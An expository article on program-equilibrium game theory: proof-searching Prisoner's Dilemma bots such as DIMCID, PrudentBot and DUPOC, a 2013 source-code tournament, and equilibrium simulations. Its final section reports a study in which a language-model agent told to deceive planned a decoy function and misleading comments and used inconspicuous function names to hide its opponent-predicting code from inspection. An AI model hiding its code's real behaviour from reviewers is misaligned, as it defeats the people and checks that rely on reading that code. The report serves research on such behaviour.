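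### A test that the tester's own action satisfies

DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", comes from the same paper as CIMCIC(k). Critch and colleagues designed it to prevent exploitation. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent would defect if DIMCID(k) cooperated. Otherwise it cooperates.

In 2022 they set the match between DIMCID(k) and CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave (C,C) as the answer. This seems obvious, because CooperateBot never defects. But whether the implication is true depends on DIMCID(k) as well:

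| DIMCID(k)'s action | "If DIMCID(k) cooperates, CooperateBot defects" |
|---|---|
| **C** | false, because DIMCID(k) cooperates and CooperateBot does not defect |
| **D** | true, because DIMCID(k) does not cooperate |

DIMCID(k) could cooperate because it finds no proof of a false statement, or defect because it finds a proof of a true one. Both outcomes are consistent with its definition, so the definition alone does not determine the outcome of the match.

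Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that DIMCID(k) defects, and that it does so against every program once k is large enough for that program. Let p be the statement that DIMCID(k) defects against its opponent, and q the statement that the opponent defects against DIMCID(k). The implication is "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". DIMCID(k)'s rule is therefore

p ↔ □ₖ(p or q),

where □ₖ means "there is a proof of at most k symbols that". The argument then runs as follows:

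1. Suppose p has a proof of at most k/2 symbols.
2. "p or q" follows from p in one step, whatever q says. For large k, "p or q" therefore has a proof of at most k symbols.
3. DIMCID(k) finds this proof, or another proof of the same statement, and defects. So p is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that p is true if it has a short proof, and the proof system can verify this. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, p is provable for every large k, so DIMCID(k) defects.

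The argument uses no facts about the opponent. If DIMCID(k) finds a proof of the implication, it defects, which makes the implication's first half false and the implication true for any opponent. Against CooperateBot the outcome is (D,C), so a program meant to prevent exploitation exploits an opponent that always cooperates.

The proof needs only the bounded theorem, not the special treatment of C and D that settled DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k). Critch and colleagues also use that theorem, so the correction applies to their setting too. It also answers a question they left open. DIMCID(k) defects against DUPOC(k) for large k, so DUPOC(k) finds no proof that DIMCID(k) cooperates, and the outcome is (D,D).

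Against any given opponent, DIMCID(k) acts like CooperateBot when the proof-length limit k is small enough and like DefectBot when k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues measure proofs so that a proof is never shorter than the statement it proves. If k is smaller than the length of the implication, DIMCID(k) therefore can't find a proof of it and cooperates, even with DefectBot.

CIMCIC(k) avoids this problem because it cooperates when it finds a proof, which makes the first half of its implication true. The table compares the four possible programs of this kind.

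| Implication | Action after a proof | First half is then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **own C implies opponent's C** (CIMCIC) | C | true | the opponent must cooperate, so it cannot exploit the program |
| **own D implies opponent's D** (DIMDID) | D | true | the opponent must defect, so the program never exploits it |
| **own C implies opponent's D** (DIMCID) | D | false | defects against any program when k is large |
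| **own D implies opponent's C** | C | false | cooperates with any program when k is large |

The last row follows from DIMCID's proof with C and D swapped. For a test of this kind to depend on the opponent, the program's response must not make the first half of the implication false.

### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot and DUPOC(k) both cooperate with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, because much of the world behaves like CooperateBot. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. On paper this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot, but nobody would cooperate with the virus by infecting their friends.

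Barasz et al. concede that the example depends on not caring about viruses. LaVictoire, a co-author, makes the same point in a post announcing the paper. If a player values the other side's welfare enough to prefer (C,C) to (D,C), the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

PrudentBot, their alternative, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- **Cooperation with PrudentBot.** Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
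- **Defection against DefectBot.** A slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent does. It defects against CooperateBot and earns 3, because CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot. This counts as a false rejection, since CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove in arithmetic, but the designer intends it.

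Some check like the one involving DefectBot is necessary for an agent to cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that any modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot. If it is provable in arithmetic that an agent cooperates with FairBot, it is also provable that FairBot cooperates with that agent, just as CooperateBot does. The agent can therefore tell the two apart only by how they treat others, such as DefectBot, which FairBot defects against and CooperateBot cooperates with.

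### Why the check needs a stronger proof system

When PrudentBot meets FairBot, it looks for a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects exactly when Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. A proof that FairBot defects would therefore also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

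Barasz and colleagues therefore run this check in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In PA+1 there is a simple proof:

1. Peano arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects.
2. Since it is consistent, it does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates.
3. FairBot's search therefore fails, and FairBot defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot's defection against DefectBot can be proved in the same way, so the DefectBot check succeeds when PrudentBot meets FairBot or a copy of itself. PrudentBot then only has to prove that its opponent cooperates, as in a match between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation.

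PrudentBot could not cooperate with its copy if it ran both checks in Peano arithmetic (PA), or both in PA+1. In the second case, proving that the copy defects against DefectBot would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The DefectBot check therefore has to use a stronger system than the other check. Making it stronger by more than one step lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming exploitable.

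### What exploiting CooperateBot costs

Other programs may react to how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot. A reader's comment on LaVictoire's post describes a sequence of such programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level runs its opponent against the level below and returns the opponent's action. Level 1 is therefore the program Duclaux and colleagues call TitForTatBot.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot at level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then defects against level 1, so level 2 defects too, and so on, giving (D,D) at every level above 0. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and reaches (C,C) at every level. PrudentBot therefore gains 1 point over FairBot at level 0 and loses 2 at each level above it. A program can secure cooperation at the high levels only by giving up its best payoff at some lower level.

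Critch and colleagues mention that programs like PrudentBot could benefit a whole population by driving out CooperateBots, which would leave DefectBot with fewer opponents to exploit.

### PrudentBot with a limit

A real program cannot search through proofs of every length, so Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one. PrudentBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates with it, and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Both searches use the same proof system and length limit.

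The two checks no longer differ in strength, so the original difficulty returns in a bounded form. To cooperate with its copy, PrudentBot(k) needs a proof of at most k symbols that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy defects because it finds no proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. Whether k symbols are enough to prove that no such proof exists is again the bounded consistency problem.

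Under the convention that it does not fit, PrudentBot(k) defects against its own copy. The table gives the outcomes for large k, with PrudentBot's action first.

| Opponent | If the proofs do not fit (the convention) | If they fit |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| **DefectBot** | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| **TitForTatBot** | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| **DBot** | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| **EBot** | (D,C) | (C,C) |
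| **DUPOC(k)** | (D,D) | (C,C) |
| **CIMCIC(k)** | (D,D) | (C,C) |
| **CUPOD(k)** | (D,C) | (D,D) |
| **PrudentBot(k)** | (D,D) | (C,C) |

Four of these outcomes do not depend on the open problem. CooperateBot and DBot cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot(k) defects against them. DefectBot always defects, and TitForTatBot defects because it copies PrudentBot(k)'s move against CooperateBot.

Under the convention, PrudentBot(k) does not reach mutual cooperation with any program in the table. It earns 12 points against the eight programs in the library, while DUPOC(k) earns 15. If the proofs do fit, PrudentBot(k) earns 10 and DUPOC(k) earns 13. The stricter test earns 3 points fewer either way, although a library with more CooperateBots would favour it.

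Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs with limits, given the right parameters, and LaVictoire suggested that a finite version of PrudentBot would be a good program to submit. The newer result shows that the choice of parameters matters, because a version of PrudentBot with equal limits may defect against itself.

Instead of using PA+1, the check involving DefectBot could use a larger limit, equal to a suitable power of k. Such a limit would also let a DUPOC program accept CupodTrollBot(k). PrudentBot would then probably cooperate with its copy, but a full argument would also have to show that the search with the smaller limit k can verify that the longer proof exists.

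### Why no program does best against every opponent

TrollBot cooperates with a program exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that this program cooperates with DefectBot. It rewards a choice that loses a point against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues introduced it to show why it is hard to say which program is best.

| Program | Payoff against DefectBot | Payoff against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | −1 | 2 |
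| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 0 | 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0 | 0 |
| **A program that cooperates only with DefectBot** | −1 | 3 |
| **Highest payoff any program can get** | 0 | 3 |

No program gets the highest payoff in both columns. To get 0 against DefectBot, a program must defect. TrollBot then defects against it, so it gets at most 0 from TrollBot. To get 3 from TrollBot, a program must cooperate with DefectBot and lose a point against DefectBot.

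The same construction works against other programs. Suppose modal agent X cooperates with some agent W, and modal agent Y defects against W. An agent that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with W will cooperate with X and defect against Y, provided it searches in a strong enough proof system. Barasz and colleagues conclude that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

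This limit arises because one opponent's action depends on how a program treats another, not because of undecidability. TrollBot searches for a proof, but a program that runs its opponent against DefectBot and returns the same action would produce the same payoffs in the table. Anyone could work out these matches in advance, and a program could carry a lookup table with the correct verdict on both opponents. It would still have to accept 0 points from DefectBot to get 3 from the other program.

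More computing time can correct some wrong predictions, but it cannot raise a program's payoff against both DefectBot and TrollBot to the maximum.

A designer could use a weaker standard, requiring only that a program choose the better action in each match given what the opponent will do. LaVictoire lists two obstacles to this among modal agents. First, each modal agent uses only a fixed number of consistency axioms, so it treats some opponents alike even though the right choice against them differs. Second, one agent can imitate another so well that no modal agent treats the two differently, even though a player could gain by exploiting only the imitator. JustBot imitates FairBot in this way.

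Barasz and colleagues leave open whether any useful notion of a best modal agent remains. They suggest studying programs with a broader test, such as a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that no program can exploit that opponent. PrudentBot tests whether the opponent is exploitable only against DefectBot, whereas this program would have to prove a statement about every possible player.

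## Which error should a program's designer accept?

No program does best against every opponent, so the choice between the two errors depends on which opponents are likely to appear. In a single match with a fixed opponent, false rejection is the better error, because it gains the tester 1 point, while a false acceptance loses it 1 point. Rejecting lowers the tester's score only if the opponent's action depends on the verdict, or if the opponent's designer can submit a different program.

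### What each verdict pays

The table gives the tester's payoff against four kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | Tester accepts | Tester rejects | Better verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 3 | reject, by 1 point |
| **Always defects** | −1 | 0 | reject, by 1 point |
| **Does what the tester does** | 2 | 0 | accept, by 2 points |
| **Does the opposite** | −1 | 3 | reject, by 4 points |

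Rejecting an opponent that does what the tester does is missed mutual cooperation, and it costs twice as much as a false acceptance. Suppose a designer cannot tell such reciprocators from opponents that ignore the tester, and that a share r of these opponents are reciprocators. Accepting them all instead of rejecting them all gains 2 points with probability r and loses 1 point otherwise, so the average gain is

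2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1.

Accepting the doubtful opponents therefore scores higher than rejecting them if more than a third of them reciprocate. The split of the rest between cooperators and defectors does not matter, because cooperating scores 1 point less than defecting against either.

Designers also respond to how a test treats their programs. A cooperating program that the test wrongly rejects receives −1, while the tester earns 3. The program's designer can then switch to DefectBot, which cuts the tester's payoff to 0, or make the program's cooperation easier for the test to recognize, which cuts it to 2. The tester's gain from a false rejection therefore lasts only until the other designer reacts. A false acceptance gives the defector 3, so other players have a reason to copy it.

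### Stable cooperation needs an unexploitable program

The argument that two copies of DUPOC(k) form a program equilibrium also applies to any program P that is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, such as CliqueBot. When both players use P, each gets 2, and a player could earn more by switching programs only if the new program exploited P.

The converse also holds for programs that always return the same action for the same text. If some permitted program exploits P, a player facing P can submit that program and get 3 instead of 2. Two copies of a program that cooperates with itself are therefore an equilibrium exactly when no permitted program exploits it. A designer who wants this kind of equilibrium must choose a sound test, and any sound test that always halts will wrongly reject its contrarian.

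ε-grounded FairBot escapes this requirement by choosing at random. If ε is at most 2/3, it cooperates with DefectBot too rarely for defection to pay better than cooperation.

### The payoffs in the eight-program library

The library of Duclaux and colleagues shows how the errors add up. One of its programs, OBot, cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. The table counts each program's outcomes against all eight programs, including a copy of itself, for large k and using the convention for undecided matches.

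| Program | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC(k)** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 1.875 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 1.625 |
| **OBot** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 1.375 |
| **CooperateBot** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.875 |
| **CUPOD(k)** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.875 |
| **EBot** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.875 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
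| **DBot** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

CUPOD(k) reaches mutual cooperation more often than DUPOC(k) but earns 8 fewer points. Only 2 points of this gap come from DBot and EBot, which DUPOC(k) wrongly rejects and CUPOD(k) cooperates with. The other 6 come from the matches against DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k). Against DUPOC(k), DUPOC(k) gets 2 points and CUPOD(k) gets −1. Against CUPOD(k), DUPOC(k) gets 3 and CUPOD(k) gets 0.

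DUPOC's lead over TitForTatBot depends on the convention, since the opposite assumption lowers its total to 13 and makes the two programs equal.

An average over the library is also a poor guide to what happens when players choose their programs. TitForTatBot scores well, but a player who expects to meet it can submit OBot and get 3. Of the eight programs, only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, EBot and DUPOC(k) cooperate with their own copies. For each of the first three, the library contains a program that exploits it, so only copies of DUPOC(k) form a cooperative equilibrium.

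### Equilibria when players can randomise

Duclaux and colleagues then let each player choose among the eight programs at random, with any probabilities. They used an exact algorithm to find 21 equilibria from which all the others follow by mixing. The equilibria fall into three separate groups:

| Group | Number of the 21 | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
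| **Full cooperation** | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | 1 | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| **Full defection** | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time.

The fully cooperative equilibria use only DUPOC(k), CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which all cooperate with one another. Each player gives DUPOC(k) a probability of at least 1/9. The other two programs are optional, and a player can use them only so often because other programs can exploit them. If a player submits CooperateBot with probability c and DUPOC(k) otherwise, DefectBot earns 3c points against that player on average. This exceeds the cooperative payoff of 2 when c is above 2/3. The same limit applies to TitForTatBot, which OBot exploits.

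### Which programs spread

A population can have several equilibria, and the simulations of Duclaux and colleagues show which one it reaches. They use replicator dynamics, a model in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. Although full defection is also an equilibrium, all 1,000 starting populations of the eight programs reached full cooperation, and these programs survived:

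| Programs that survived | Runs |
|---|---|
| **DUPOC(k), CooperateBot and TitForTatBot** | 955 |
| **DUPOC(k) and TitForTatBot** | 30 |
| **DUPOC(k) alone** | 8 |
| **DUPOC(k) and CooperateBot** | 7 |

DUPOC(k) survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%.

DUPOC(k) can also enter a population of defectors. If a share x of the population is DUPOC(k) and the rest is DefectBot, DUPOC(k) earns 2x on average, because it cooperates with its copies and DefectBot cannot exploit it. DefectBot earns 0. DUPOC(k) therefore spreads from any starting share, but very slowly while x is small. CooperateBot cannot do this, since it loses a point in every match with DefectBot.

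Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven, ten and twelve programs and found the same three levels of cooperation among the equilibria. Some populations fell short of full cooperation only with the ten-program library, which adds the two trolls. But all four libraries contain DUPOC(k), so these checks do not show what happens without it.

The table of outcomes answers that question for the eight-program library. Without DUPOC(k), no fully cooperative equilibrium remains:

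1. If two players always reach mutual cooperation without DUPOC(k), at least one of them uses only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot. The remaining possibilities are CUPOD(k) and OBot, which cooperate only with programs from this group of four.
2. OBot gets 2 points from CooperateBot and 3 from each of the other three, so it earns more than 2 against any mixture that includes one of those three.
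3. The only mixture left is CooperateBot alone, and DefectBot gets 3 points from it.

Cooperation in these simulations therefore depends on at least one program having a sound test that recognises the program's own copies. In the twelve-program library, CIMCIC(k) can also be such a program.

### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

A common objection to cooperation of this kind is that it undermines itself. Once everyone cooperates, a conditional cooperator earns no more than an unconditional one. Chance can then increase the share of unconditional cooperators until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit, and cooperation collapses.

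The equilibria above have this weakness. In a population of DUPOC(k) and CooperateBot, every match gives both sides a payoff of 2, so nothing keeps the two programs' shares fixed. If CooperateBot's share drifts above two thirds, DefectBot earns more than 2 and can spread. The problem is worse if running a proof search lowers DUPOC(k)'s payoff even slightly, because CooperateBot then earns more and spreads even without random drift.

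Replicator dynamics also shows what happens after DefectBot enters. Let c, p and d be the shares of CooperateBot, DUPOC(k) and DefectBot. Their average payoffs are:

- **CooperateBot:** 2(c + p) − d
- **DUPOC(k):** 2(c + p)
- **DefectBot:** 3c

DefectBot does better than DUPOC(k) only while c is more than 2p. As DefectBot spreads, it reduces the share of CooperateBot, the program it exploits. DUPOC(k)'s payoff exceeds the population's average by 2pd, so its share never falls while defectors are present. Cooperation eventually recovers, with fewer unconditional cooperators than before.

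Recovery is slow if p is small, and it fails if chance has already removed every DUPOC(k). That leaves only CooperateBot and DefectBot, and DefectBot takes over until someone submits DUPOC(k) again. The objection is right that cooperation can collapse, but the collapse is permanent only if all the conditional cooperators disappear.

The simulations of Duclaux and colleagues do not test this, because their equation leaves out chance and new programs. In 955 of the 1,000 runs, the population ended as a mixture of three programs that earned equal payoffs, and random changes could shift that mixture in any direction.

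A designer can slow the drift by deliberately making false rejections. In a population of programs that defect against CooperateBot but cooperate with each other, as PrudentBot does when proof length is unlimited, a CooperateBot earns −1 while the others earn 2, so it cannot spread by chance. FairBot can still spread by chance among PrudentBots, because they cooperate with it, and if it replaced them all, CooperateBot could then spread too.

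### Programs that see the opponent imperfectly

All the programs so far read the opponent's exact source code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a belief about the opponent, meaning a probability for each program in the library. Each program works out which possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least α, the caution parameter.

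Suppose a version of DUPOC(k) believes that its opponent is DUPOC(k) with probability 0.7 and DefectBot with probability 0.3. It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. A lower α makes false acceptances more likely, and a higher α makes the program more likely to reject a cooperator or miss mutual cooperation. DUPOC(k) can be exploited in this setting because the real opponent may be one to which it gave a low probability, even though its proofs about the opponents it considers are still correct.

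Duclaux and colleagues define the transparency level as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 means that the signal supplies about 1.44 bits on average. They produced behavioural signals, which tend to make programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and syntactic signals, which tend to do the same for programs with similar source code.

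For each caution level, they looked for the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population at or above these thresholds reached full cooperation, and nearly all populations below them ended in mutual defection. With α = 0.8 and behavioural signals, for example, every population cooperated fully at a transparency of 0.48, and mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at 0.47. The exceptions below the thresholds were in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where the populations cycled among four programs and mutual cooperation occurred in about a fifth of matches.

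More cautious programs need better information to recognise each other. At α = 1, a program cooperates only if it would cooperate with every opponent it considers possible, so any remaining doubt can prevent cooperation.

To support cooperation, information about an opponent's program also has to show what the program will do. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they choose, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, a player might observe how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. If the real match differs recognisably from the tests, the other player can submit a program that passes every test and defects in the match.

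These experiments do not show how cautious an individual designer should be, because all programs in a run had the same α and the thresholds therefore compare whole populations, not a single player's choices. The thresholds also depend on the library and on the convention for undecided matches. Under the opposite convention, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also occurs in some ranges of low transparency and disappears in between.

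### A tournament in 2013

Members of the online forum LessWrong tried out these choices in a tournament. According to its announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, entrants submitted programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, that received the opponent's source code. The sample entry cooperated exactly when the opponent cooperated with one particular CooperateBot, the same rule that TitForTatBot follows. Duclaux and colleagues later took some of their programs from this tournament.

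*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) describes a tournament of 21 programs. The top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all three ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. The winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

Chance affected the ranking, since each pair played only once. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader of Mennen's post ran the tournament another 100 times, their average scores were within 0.1 points of each other. Ranked on average scores, the original winner fell to third, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh.

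The program with the highest average, 37.08, cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any program simulating it twice would run out of time and get nothing. The runner-up, with 36.15, simulated its opponent and copied the result, but only if the opponent could reproduce its own source code correctly. Its designer had expected many similar programs and frequent mutual cooperation, but in the original run it never cooperated.

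Both programs rejected nearly every opponent. This worked because most entries were simple, so few of them would have rewarded acceptance. Rejecting an opponent that plays at random gains a point, just as rejecting CooperateBot does.

False acceptances were common among the other entries. One commenter checked the programs that had cooperated with the runner-up and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot. Apart from those two, one program looked for particular words in the opponent's text. It cooperated with the runner-up because the text contained "quine", and it would have cooperated with DefectBot because "quine", "eval" and "thread" were all missing. A programmer can add or remove such words without changing a program's behaviour, so they are poor evidence of cooperation.

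### Programs written by language models

Large language models can now write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict cooperation from source code. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

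The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the strategies. Its accuracy was 84.2% when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code, so it did not rely much on words like "cooperate". Models did worse on strategies that choose at random, which no one can always predict. These results are for models available in 2025. Accuracy counts both errors alike, so the scores do not show whether the models more often trusted defectors or rejected cooperators.

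In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each match of ten rounds, both agents saw the other's code and could rewrite their own, and they did this for ten matches. The researchers gave the agents one of three goals:

- **Payoff:** get the highest score.
- **Cooperative payoff:** get a high score while cooperating where possible and without deceiving the opponent.
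- **Deceptive payoff:** get a high score, misleading the opponent where this helps.

All three types of agent scored best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote programs that defended against the opponent's previous program.

This is weaker evidence about the one-shot game, because in a ten-round match a program that wrongly trusts a defector loses one round and can defect in the next. The agents' programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and later relied mainly on the history of moves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and resembled tit for tat, which defects after the opponent does.

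Source code can be misleading. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins. One deceptive agent worked out its opponent's simple rule from the previous match, then planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It intended to hide this behind a decoy function and comments that described an ordinary greedy strategy. The finished program omitted the decoy and the comments but kept the prediction, under inconspicuous function names. A test that judged the program by those names could easily have missed what it did.

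Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the three types of agent. In the Coin Game, the agents that only sought a high score took over from every starting mixture. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting mixture determined which one prevailed.

In a smaller experiment on missed mutual cooperation, researchers asked two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3, which could not coordinate, to write programs that cooperate if the opponent's code is similar. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After both had cooperated in a round, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two CliqueBots written separately would almost certainly have defected throughout. But these programs played only each other, and a looser similarity test could also lead them to cooperate with a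 defector that imitates their code.
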